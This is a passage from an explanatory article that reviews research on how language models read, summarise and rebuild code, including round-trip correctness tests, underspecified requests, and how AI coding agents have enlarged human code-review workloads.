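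Replacing the names also changed what the summaries described. With the original names, GPT-4o identified one class as the game Minesweeper and explained how a player wins. With the names replaced, it described the code line by line, mentioning updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, but did not mention the game. The purpose was probably still recoverable here, since a programmer who knows Minesweeper might well recognise a grid whose cells count certain neighbours.

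In a second task, Le and colleagues asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on names, so renaming removes no information the models need. They used 37 complex programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Renaming still lowered accuracy in most cases. With plain placeholders such as `var1`, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on ClassEval and from 82.9% to 75.5% on LiveCodeBench.

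Loss of meaning can't fully explain why changing names lowers models' scores. On LiveCodeBench, every model scored lower when names were strings of near-identical characters than when they suggested the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. Llama 4 scored 80.2% with the original names, 75.5% with misleading ones and 56.4% with lookalike ones. Some of the drop presumably comes from difficulty telling the names apart.

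Familiar names also seem to have helped GPT-4o recall programs from its training data, along with their outputs. When the researchers gave the LiveCodeBench programs new inputs, GPT-4o answered with the output for the old input 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalikes and twice with misleading names. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the size of these effects may differ in newer ones.

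Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result on a narrower task in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*. They showed three models from 2024 tens of thousands of functions from real Java projects. The models rated how likely each function was to implement a particular one of seven algorithms, such as binary search or bubble sort. With random identifiers, GPT-4o mini still found 88% of the true implementations, down from 92%, and Mixtral found 85%, down from 90%. Llama 3.1 rose from 80% to 84% according to the results table, but according to the paper's text all three declined.

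The models also raised fewer false alarms without the names. The share of Mixtral's detections that were correct rose from 59% to 76%. The researchers suggest that names had been misleading the models, for example when a function called `sort` did not use bubble sort. However, the task was easier than writing a summary, because the prompt named the algorithm and the model only had to confirm or reject it. These are also textbook algorithms, which models will have seen in many versions.

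Restoring the names themselves is much harder for models. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) ran 51 recent Java projects through tools that companies use to disguise their code by replacing names. Three models then proposed a name for each replaced identifier. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced exact matches for 9.9% of the original names when it saw only the function in question, and for 16.4% when it also saw the surrounding class, the function's callers and the functions it calls. Another model, OLMo, gained almost nothing from context beyond an outline of the class. Names of data fields were the easiest to recover, at up to 32.9%.

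Exact recovery is a harsh standard, since `getResource` is a reasonable guess for a function originally called `getURL`. On a measure that gives credit for related words, DeepSeek scored about 60 out of 100. That is less impressive than it sounds, because an older tool that recovered no names exactly scored 45. The disguised code also kept the names of standard library functions, which reveal a lot about what the code does. For example, a function that calls `canRead` and `isDirectory` obviously deals with files.

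The experiments rule out the idea that models connect code and language through names alone. Jin and Rinard's model tracked a robot through programs that had no names, and Neumüller's models recognised most algorithms after the names were removed. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that models represent what a whole program does in the same form as a description of it. Wu and colleagues looked for that match between functions and specifications and often failed to find it. Models rely on names most when working out what a program is for, partly because the program's instructions often don't contain that information.

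## What is lost between a description and a program

An English sentence settles only a few of the cases that a program has to handle, so a model that turns a request into a program has to add details the user never gave, and it can add the wrong ones. A model that describes a program has to leave details out, or the description would be as long as the code. It may leave out something important or say something untrue about the program.

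### Gaps in a request

Suppose a customer places two orders, one for 100 and one for 50, then returns the second for a refund. The list now has three rows for this customer, 100, 50 and −50, and the last is marked as a refund. The refund program skips that row and averages the other two, which gives 75. But the manager may have wanted to ignore any order that the shop later refunded. Then only the order for 100 counts, and the average is 100. The phrase "leaving out refunds" fits both readings. The right answer is 75 if the manager wants to know how much people spend when they order, and 100 if the manager wants to know the value of the orders people keep.

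A description is *underspecified* if several programs with different behaviour would all satisfy it. The manager's sentence has at least two more gaps. It leaves open whether a customer with no orders left to average should appear in the table with a zero or not at all, and whether to round the averages to whole cents. Each of the three gaps can be filled in two ways, and every combination makes sense, so the sentence allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 programs with different behaviour, and ten such gaps would allow 1,024.

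The model has to pick one of the eight, and the data may make one choice more likely. The rows don't record which order a refund belongs to, so a program that ignores refunded orders would have to match refunds to orders by amount, which fails when the shop gives a partial refund, while skipping the marked rows takes two lines. The test from the first section doesn't guard against a wrong choice, because its expected answer of 50 for Ana is correct only if refunded orders count, and her average would otherwise be 40.

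A programmer in this position might ask the manager. Models have often failed to ask. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that leading code models of the time wrote code without asking a question in over 63% of ambiguous cases. The survey also describes a remedy called ClarifyGPT, in which the model writes several programs for the same request and a computer checks whether they behave the same. If they don't, the request is probably ambiguous, and the model asks the user a question about it. On a set of beginner-level Python problems, GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 80.80% with this method, up from 70.96%.

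Comparing several of a model's programs can reveal an unclear description only if the programs disagree, and often they don't. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests show that its creators wanted the largest whole number. Ten of the model's programs would all have agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

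To measure how common this is, Richter and Papadakis had three models write programs for each task until two of them behaved differently or a fixed number had behaved the same. The number *k* of identical programs needed follows from a short formula:

*k* = log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*)

If *k* generated programs all behave identically, one can conclude, with at most a *δ* chance of error, that no more than a share *ε* of further programs would behave differently. If *δ* and *ε* are both 5%, *k* is 59. But even 59 programs that agree can all be wrong. The models' programs converged on a single wrong behaviour in about 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, 11% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that researchers generally regard as well specified. On versions of MBPP with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the rate could exceed 50%.

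Only some of these cases come from gaps in the description. A model may, for example, make the same mistake every time on a hard contest problem from LiveCodeBench. The altered MBPP descriptions no longer contain the answer, so a careful programmer would often guess wrong too. The problem for the user is that nothing in the programs shows that anything had to be guessed.

### Omissions and errors in a summary

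The shop's manager could try to catch a wrong guess by asking the model to describe the program it wrote. A good description will leave out most of the code, including details the manager doesn't need, such as the fact that the program builds three tables. But it may also leave out the guess. "Return each customer's average order value, leaving out refunds" is true of both the program that gives 75 and the one that gives 100. The manager could get the original sentence back, word for word, and take it as confirmation.

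Descriptions can also contain false statements. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had three models each describe 100 Python and Java functions that depend on code defined elsewhere. Three people checked the 300 summaries. Of the errors they found, 35% misdescribed what the code does, often because the model had misinterpreted another function that the code calls. Another 33% were statements that nobody could verify from the code, such as where people use the function. Wrong data types made up 15% and wrong names 14%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a summary contains one. The three models, which included GPT-4 and CodeLlama, are well behind current ones.

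Bae and colleagues built an automatic checker, also called ReFEree. It splits a summary into sentences and looks up the definitions of the functions, classes and variables that the code refers to. A language model then checks each sentence for each of the four kinds of error, and the score is the share of checks that find no error. A five-sentence summary gets 20 checks, so if two of them find errors, its score is 0.9.

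To test the checker on summaries with plenty of errors, the team had ChatGPT describe 2,055 functions and plant at least one error in each summary. One function converts the host name in a web address to plain ASCII characters. According to its summary, the function returns a list of parts, but it returns a complete address. The summary also recommends the function for web crawlers, which the code never mentions. Someone who hadn't read the code would have no reason to doubt either statement.

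ReFEree's scores had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java. The best of 13 other methods reached 0.40 and 0.41, and measures that count words shared with a reference summary were close to zero for Python. Looking up the definitions accounted for most of the gain. These correlations are modest, and they were measured on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. More importantly for the manager, ReFEree doesn't penalise omissions, so it would give "Computes averages from a list of orders" a perfect score.

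### Rebuilding the program from its description

An omission is easy to miss when reading a description, but it tends to show up in a round-trip test, when a model has to rebuild the program from it. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, define the score of a piece of code *x* as an average:

RTC(*x*) = E[sim(*x̂*, *x*)], with *y* drawn from *M*(*x*) and *x̂* drawn from *M*⁻¹(*y*)

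Here *M* is a model that describes code, *y* is its description, *M*⁻¹ is a model that writes code from a description, and *x̂* is the rebuilt code. The function sim gives 1 if the rebuilt code passes the original's tests and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, the team averaged sim over three descriptions, trying once to rebuild the code from each.

One of their examples is a function from an open-source library that goes through a list and returns the items that haven't appeared among the last *n*. Once its record of recent items is full, a few lines in the middle adjust the count for the oldest one. The team cut out these lines, and Google's Gemini Pro described them three times. The first description left out the condition that the record must be full, and the third was wrong. Only the code rebuilt from the second description passed the tests, so the score was 1/3. That code removed the oldest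 item from the record, whereas the original only looked it up. The difference had no effect in that setting, so the tests were right to accept the code.

A model can sometimes guess the missing lines from the code around them, whatever the description. To correct for this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with an uninformative comment *ε*, "TODO: Implement.", and subtracted the result:

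Lift(*x*) = RTC(*x*) − E[sim(*x̂*, *x*)], with *x̂* drawn from *M*⁻¹(*ε*)

On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder had a round-trip score of 40.2% and a lift of 30.4 points, so it could rebuild 9.8% of the functions without a description. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, scored 8.3% with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help it rebuild the functions.

Across seven models, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of HumanEval problems the models solved from human-written descriptions. The correlation was also 0.96 on a benchmark of data-science notebooks. A high correlation is easy to get from seven models of very different ability, but the pattern also held among three versions of PaLM 2 with the same number of parameters. The method needs code that already has tests but no human-written descriptions, so Allamanis and colleagues could apply it to 5,961 pieces of code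 from 58 open-source projects. Scores there varied widely. They were very good for a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest for a tool that analyses Python code.

A round trip can also start from a request. In IdentityChain, which Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, a model writes a program from a human description, summarises its own program, and writes another program from the summary. *InverseCoder* (2024) expresses the same kind of check as a formula, in which *x* is now the request, *M* writes code and *M*⁻¹ describes it:

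*M*(*M*⁻¹(*M*(*x*))) = *M*(*x*)

The equals sign means only that the two programs behave the same, so both can be wrong. If the manager asks for averages and the model writes a program that returns totals, describes it correctly, and then writes another program that returns totals, the model is consistent but wrong. The two approaches seem to conflict on this point, because Min and colleagues treat consistency as separate from accuracy, while Allamanis and colleagues found that their scores tracked accuracy closely. The difference probably arises because the test used by Allamanis and colleagues starts from working code and requires the rebuilt version to pass that code's tests, so a model that can't write correct programs can't score well.

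According to Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, IdentityChain also showed that models often write programs and descriptions that look correct separately but contradict each other. Their own study tests reversal without English summaries. The models received the code of a compression algorithm and had to work out, without running it, what it would output for a given input, or which input had produced a given output. Run-length encoding, the simplest of the four algorithms, turns "aaab" into (a, 3), (b, 1).

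The team tested 15 open models of up to 33 billion parameters on 250 inputs. Given five attempts at each input, the strongest model, QwQ-32B, worked out the run-length encoding for 57.6% of them and reversed it for 53.2%. For arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1, the figures were 27.6% and 2.3%. No model produced a correct Huffman encoding, which gives common characters shorter codes, although QwQ-32B decoded 7.9% of the Huffman encodings it was given. Training QwQ-32B on worked examples raised most of its scores but left Huffman encoding at zero. These models are far weaker than today's best, and following an algorithm step by step is a different skill from summarising it. Still, the results suggest that a model that handles a program well in one direction may not handle it well in reverse.

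Allamanis and colleagues used round trips to compare models, while *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses them to grade individual summaries. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rebuilds the function from the summary. SONAR then runs the original and rebuilt functions on many generated inputs and records the share on which their outputs match. The two researchers independently compared pairs of summaries of the same function and agreed on which was more correct in 84 cases. SONAR gave the better summary the higher score in 96% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Flash but only read the code and the summary, did so in 60% and 51%. Part of that gap may exist because a model that gave both summaries the same score was counted as wrong. Even so, running the rebuilt code seems to reveal errors that the models missed by reading.

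All these tests used single functions or shorter pieces of code. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested eleven whole files from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Gemini 3.5 Flash described each file, then rebuilt it from the description and a list of the names that other files use. On average, the rebuilt files passed 32% of their tests, and four passed none in any of three runs. The only file that passed all its tests in every run was 48 lines long, and its description was 1.57 times the length of the code. The longest file, at 2,470 lines, had a description 0.22 times the length of its code and failed every test. The correlation between the description's length relative to the code and the share of tests passed was 0.88. However, the four shortest files also had the longest descriptions relative to their code, so the correlation may partly reflect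 that short files are easier to rebuild.

The descriptions had mostly lost small, exact details, such as the precise wording of an output, a rule that an object must never change, or an *import* (a line that loads code from another file). A single wrong import or syntax error could stop one of the larger files from loading and make it fail all its tests.

Better instructions recovered many of these details. Arman and Molybog had a model repeatedly revise the prompt used to generate descriptions, keeping the versions that raised the round-trip score. The final prompt asked for every import, the exact values of constants, and the conditions for every error and result. In a further experiment, a model had to fix a reported problem in each of the eleven files without seeing the file. With only the problem report, its versions passed 8% of the tests on average. Adding descriptions from the original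 prompt raised this to 21%, and descriptions from the improved prompt raised it to 71%. Three of the four files that had failed every round trip now passed at least 95% of the tests. Much of the loss therefore came from the instructions the model was given for writing descriptions.

Arman and Molybog note that a faithful description of a single file is about as long as the file. They also found no benefit from descriptions when the model could read the code. In their largest comparison, a model solved 33 of 58 problems from the problem report alone and 29 with a compact description added, a difference that chance could easily explain.

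### What a round-trip score can't show

Round-trip tests reward line-by-line paraphrase, and the model could even copy the code into the description. Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters for this reason, and warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to copy.

Dristi and Dwyer measure how abstract a summary is by having three models write three programs each from it and comparing the nine results. The programs differ more when the summary describes only what the function achieves than when it dictates the data structures and variable names, and greater differences give the summary a higher abstraction score. Most of the eleven models they tested scored between 0.75 and 1 for correctness but only between 0.25 and 0.5 for abstraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.88 for correctness, often described the code step by step and reused words from it.

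Abstraction and correctness don't always conflict. When the prompt asked for correctness, abstraction, brevity and natural language, or gave examples, abstraction improved by up to 10 percentage points and correctness hardly changed. The best level of abstraction depends on what the summary is for. With more abstract summaries, models did better at finding equivalent code in another language but worse at writing tests. Brevity and natural wording made almost no difference to the models' performance, but they may well matter to people. Dristi and Dwyer didn't test whether the higher-scoring summaries helped people do any task better.

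A second weakness of the test is that a model can make the same mistake in both directions. Python's `round` function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. Suppose a model wrongly treats `round` as rounding halves up. Given a program that uses `round`, it writes the description "rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up". When it rebuilds the program from that description, it uses `round` again. The two programs behave identically, so the test passes even though the description is false.

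Using a different model to rebuild the code helps, because a model that knew how `round` works would write different code, and an input of 2.5 would expose the error. Dristi and Dwyer did this for most of their summaries. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both steps, because otherwise one model's poor descriptions would lower another's score for writing code. Even separate models learn from much the same public code, so they may share a misconception. SONAR also gives the rebuilding model the function's name and doesn't subtract a baseline, so a poor summary could still score well if the name is something like `is_palindrome`, given how much models rely on names.

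A round trip can fail because of the description or because of the model that rebuilt the code, and the score doesn't show which. Arman and Molybog tried two open-weight models for rebuilding, and both failed on every file because they invented imports, regardless of the description. Trying several models on the same description would help identify the cause, since a failure they all share more likely comes from the description. When Dristi and Dwyer replaced Gemini with two other models, correctness scores changed by only about 0.05 on average, so the choice of model seems to matter little for short functions.

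Even a perfect round trip shows only that the description fits the program, not that the program does what the user wanted. Arman and Molybog wrote a small access-control program that applied its rules in the order listed, although the intended policy was to apply them by priority. A documentation tool correctly reported that the program ignored priority, but no description based on the code alone could have included the intended policy. When a model had to add a function that followed that policy, it failed in all four attempts with this documentation and succeeded in all four with a description that included the policy.

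### Descriptions the user can correct

Only the manager knows which reading of "leaving out refunds" is right. They could choose by comparing results on an example customer, or from a description that shows what the program does and lets them change it. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that provides such descriptions for Excel users who don't write code. A user types a request, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, turns it into a Python program that the user never sees. The system then restates the program in English as a list of steps, which Liu and colleagues call a *grounded utterance*. The user can edit the steps and submit them as a new request.

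In one example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their total hours in space and a comma-separated list of their missions. The journalist asks the system to "calculate average mission length", and some cells in the new column stay empty. The second step shows that the program divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS was the label for Space Shuttle flights, so astronauts who flew only on other spacecraft have a count of zero and get no average. The journalist changes the step to count the commas and add one, runs it again, and gets the right averages.

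Fixed rules produce the steps from the program's structure without a language model, so a misreading by Codex can't carry over into them. When Liu and colleagues fed the steps back to Codex unedited, the new program gave the same output about 85% of the time, for both the 126 benchmark requests and the 191 from their user study. The rules cover only some Python operations, and in the study they failed to produce steps for 13 of 159 requests.

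The study compared two groups of twelve people on three spreadsheet tasks. One group saw the grounded steps. The other had a similar panel for writing their own steps, with general advice such as "specify the type of result you expect". Everyone completed every task. The group with grounded steps took longer on average (about 33 minutes, compared with 28) and needed more attempts, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups also did not clearly differ in reported effort or ease of use.

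The groups differed in how they dealt with mistakes. People who saw the grounded steps recognised more often that a result was partly right and built on it, moving on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. In a task to count the Super Bowls New Orleans had won, one participant saw from the steps that the program had used the column "Host City" and redirected it to "Winner". Participants also copied the wording of the steps into later requests, and several felt more confident in the results. But since both groups completed every task, the study can't show whether that confidence would be justified if a program were wrong in a less obvious way.

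For the refund program, the first step might be "select rows where is_refund is false". A manager who knows how the shop records returns could tell from this that a returned order still counts. However, the tasks in the study needed only a line or two of Python. The method restates every operation, so longer programs produce longer lists of steps.

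## How much code people can review

A professional reviewer may face several hundred changed lines at once, many of which call code outside the pull request. How much of this a single reviewer can check depends on how people understand code.

### From lines to purpose and back

A reader given the version of the refund program with single-letter names and no docstring has little to suggest its purpose, so they have to work *bottom-up*, starting from individual lines. Two lines together keep a running total, two more keep a count, and dividing the total by the count gives an average. The reader combines these steps into one statement about what the thirteen-line program computes.

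With the original names, most programmers would work *top-down*. They would infer the purpose from the name `average_order_value` and expect a sum, a count, a division and, because of the docstring, a line that excludes refunds. They would look for each of these and skim the rest. This is much faster, but a reader who expects line 6 to exclude refunds may overlook a stray `not` there.

Experienced programmers know many stock solutions to common problems, such as keeping a running total. Researchers call these solutions *plans*. A reader who recognises a plan can remember several lines as a single unit, or *chunk*. This helps because *working memory*, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few items. An expert might remember the refund program as "skip refunds, total and count per customer, divide", while a beginner tries to keep track of each line separately.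 Even experts can't chunk everything. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reviewing a book on code review, says that developers reading a function keep going back to the variable definitions. It takes this as a sign that short-term memory doesn't hold much, and recommends functions short enough to fit on one page.

A reviewer has to judge the code as well as understand it. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud as they worked through 25 real changes from their own queues. The researchers started from Stanley Letovsky's theory that a programmer's mental model of a program has three layers: what the program is for, what it does, and the links between the two. For the refund program, the linking layer would connect "leaving out refunds" to lines 6 and 7. If a reviewer can't find any lines that serve one of the program's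 purposes, the program may be missing something. The researchers found that reviewers also compare the code with the solution they expected and the one they would consider ideal.

Those expectations often come from the author's account of the change. The reviewers referred to the title and description of the pull request in 21 of the 25 reviews, usually before they looked at any code. A description that is wrong in the same way as the code can therefore mislead a reviewer.

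The reviewers read small and large changes differently. They mostly read changes of up to 176 lines from top to bottom. With larger ones, some reviewers dealt with the easy parts first, some began with the core of the change, and others split it into parts. Splitting a change makes it easier to keep in mind, but the reviewer can lose sight of the whole, and in two cases the reviewer read the entire change again at the end to make up for this. (The figure of 176 lines comes from a single change in a small sample, so it isn't a general limit.)

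Some reviewers didn't try to understand everything. One reviewed only part of a change because it was "impossible to fit [it] into my head". Another said of very large pull requests, "I trust in the CI", meaning the tests that run automatically. The researchers had recruited people with a reputation as excellent reviewers or at least ten years of experience, so less experienced reviewers may well review less thoroughly.

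The observations don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. Gonçalves and colleagues cite Fregnan and others, who found that reviewers comment less on files that appear later in a change and are worse at finding defects in the last ones. If so, the order a tool lists files in affects which defects reviewers miss.

### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Programmers have tried to measure how well reviews work since the 1970s. In 1976, Michael Fagan introduced *inspections*, in which a small team with assigned roles prepared separately, met to go through the code, and checked the corrections afterwards. According to the history of code review in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Fagan reported that inspections found most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases. Such a percentage can include only errors that somebody eventually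 found, so the true share was lower if any were never found.

Later research cast doubt on the need for a meeting. Lawrence Votta found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone, and another comparison found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without meetings. Modern code review keeps the individual reading but drops the meeting, and usually the trained moderator and formal follow-up as well. Fagan's 80% is therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer does when looking at a pull request between other tasks.

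The most widely quoted limits for modern code review are to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. They come from a study at Cisco, the network equipment maker, that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers of Cisco's conferencing software reviewed every change before it entered the codebase, using a tool that automatically recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects found. SmartBear, which sold the tool, analysed the data and summarised the results in CM Crossroads, an online publication.

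The summary gives totals of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few very large changes account for much of the total, or developers often exceeded the limit that SmartBear later based on their reviews.

SmartBear measured review quality by *defect density*, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, and it was below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. But a low density can mean that the reviewer missed defects or that the code had few to find. A 1,000-line change that renames a function throughout a codebase will probably contain fewer defects per line than 100 lines of new calculations. Nobody assigned large and small changes to reviewers at random, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

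The same problem affects another finding. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand. These reviews found hardly any defects, which made them the worst in the study by defect density. SmartBear considered two explanations. Authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only that the code matched them. The company examined 300 of these reviews and settled on the first explanation, partly because reviewers often argued with the notes. That seems reasonable, but it makes low defect density a good sign, when SmartBear treated it as a bad sign everywhere else.

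The second explanation deserves more attention now that models can explain their own code at length. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after developers began working with AI agents.

The limit on reading speed has a further weakness, which follows from how the quantities are defined:

defects per line = (defects per hour) / (lines per hour)

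According to the summary, reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and more only when they had fewer than 150 lines to read. At a steady 15 an hour, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines, someone reading 500 finds 30, and someone reading 1,000 finds 15. The number found per 1,000 lines falls smoothly as speed rises, with no sudden drop at 400 lines an hour. More likely, people find defects at a fairly steady pace, so reading the same code twice as fast will find about half as many.

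SmartBear derived the one-hour limit from the other two, at most 400 lines at once and at most 400 lines an hour, but it doesn't follow from them. Reading 400 lines at the maximum speed takes an hour, so reading them more slowly takes longer. At 200 lines an hour, it takes two hours. The summary's other argument, that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes of demanding work, is a better reason for the limit.

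According to a popular version of the guidelines, reviewers who follow them will find 70% to 90% of the defects. The Cisco measurements can't support this, because the tool could count only the defects that reviewers found, not those they missed. The figure of 15 defects an hour doesn't distinguish code that gives wrong results from code that works but will be hard to maintain, and many of the requests reviewers make concern maintenance.

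Four hundred lines an hour is still useful for rough planning, though it doesn't guarantee quality. At that speed, the refund program takes about two minutes to review. A program of 10,000 lines, which a model can write in an afternoon, takes 25 hours, or more than three full working days. At 200 lines an hour, it takes 50 hours. Developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on code review, according to Houck (2026) in *What are code reviews even for?*, a newsletter from DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. In a 40-hour week, that is 2.8 hours, enough for 1,120 lines at the faster speed, so one reviewer would need almost nine weeks to read the 10,000-line program.

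### What AI agents have done to review queues

Chen and Stratton's study comes closest to showing how AI changes the load on reviewers. They compared firms that had adopted AI coding agents with firms that hadn't yet, over the same months. The difference measures the agents' effect if the two groups would have developed similarly without them. The time firms spent on security checks, legal approval and trials varied widely, and Chen and Stratton argue that these delays had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

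*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) sets out the results of the November 2026 version of a paper covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, the number of lines of code rose by 44% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%. (The August version, whose data ended in March, put the increases at 30% and 23%.) The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change, and the August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revision.

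Longer pull requests can't explain much of this. If lines grew by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%, far less than its review time did. Woodruff reports that, in Chen and Stratton's model, the code arriving for review is of lower quality than before, which would explain the extra comments. Reviewers with more open pull requests may also take longer to get back to each one.

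The number of tasks that firms completed rose by 13.7%, a result on the edge of statistical significance and much smaller than the rise in code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued that most teams approve the extra code with little review, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks reviewers are catching the problems and sending changes back. The results are consistent with this, though he points out that bug reports don't measure outages and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

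The data come from Jellyfish, which sells such analytics and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Chen and Stratton state that the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information. Jellyfish promoted the work as joint research in a press release (Jellyfish, 2026).

Hiring more reviewers would help less than one might expect, because new employees don't know the code. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, whereas a reviewer picked at random would have known it only 17.2% of the time. Similarly, Gonçalves and colleagues observed a reviewer who moved quickly through a change because she had long been checking everything that went into the project. She said an entirely new kind of change could take her an hour. People who leave more of the writing to agents may be slower to learn the code.

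Woodruff also describes a projection from Chen and Stratton's model. If review stays at its present speed, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, but if review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. This five-year projection depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and it doesn't show whether the faster reviews would be good.

Other figures describe trends rather than effects. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a year, the number of significant lines per human-submitted change grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer submitted about three times as many lines as a year before. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta attributes more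 than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents, but this is the company's own estimate, from a paper about its system for automatically approving low-risk changes.

Companies that sell products for software teams agree that pull requests have grown but disagree about how much. Houck reports that DX found the median pull request grew by 64%. According to Platform Engineering (2026), Jellyfish estimates that AI has made pull requests about 18% larger, mostly because the code is wordier. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an analysis by another vendor, Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily had pull requests 154% larger on average and review times 91% longer. Those teams may also have differed from the others in many other ways. Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing averages with medians, since a few enormous pull requests raise an average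 much more than a median.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 67% said pull requests had grown, 38% said reviews had slowed down and 25% said they had sped up. Most respondents (82%) said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. When asked how well they understood that code, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

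### A company that doubled its output

When the review queue grows, reviewers can take longer to get through it, as they did in Chen and Stratton's data, or do less for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the second response in detail at one mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

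The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The figures on review are weaker evidence about cause, because they show only how the company as a whole changed over time.

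The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, about 1.7 times the length. Together, these changes would give each reviewer roughly 3.5 times as many lines.

The company closed the gap mainly with automated reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at around half of all pull requests, but their number rose greatly because there were far more pull requests.

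These figures suggest that individual reviewers' capacity for careful work barely changed. The share of pull requests with human comments fell from 39% to 21% while the total grew 3.1 times, so the number with comments grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in reviewers. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, especially of a simple change, so the number of comments is only a rough guide to attention.

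AI may not be the whole reason for lighter reviews. In Awan's study of 103 code repositories, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers began working with agents. The same happened in repositories with no agent activity, which suggests a wider change in how people review code. Chen and Stratton found slower reviews, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Chen and Stratton's estimates are for firms and Awan followed individual developers.

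Less human review should let more bugs through, unless the automated reviewers catch them. He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They also checked what developers did in the 7 and 14 days after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as written by AI. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The differences were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, well within what chance could produce.

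He and colleagues call the result on bug fixes suggestive, because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the original change. The test would also miss a bug that a colleague fixed, or one that nobody noticed for a month. The share of reversals is hard to interpret too, since it can fall because the total number of pull requests has grown so much. The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but the measures could have missed slower damage, such as rare failures or code that becomes harder to change. By April 2026, nearly a third of the company's pull requests had no human reviewer who might have noticed such damage.

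## How well people judge programs written by models

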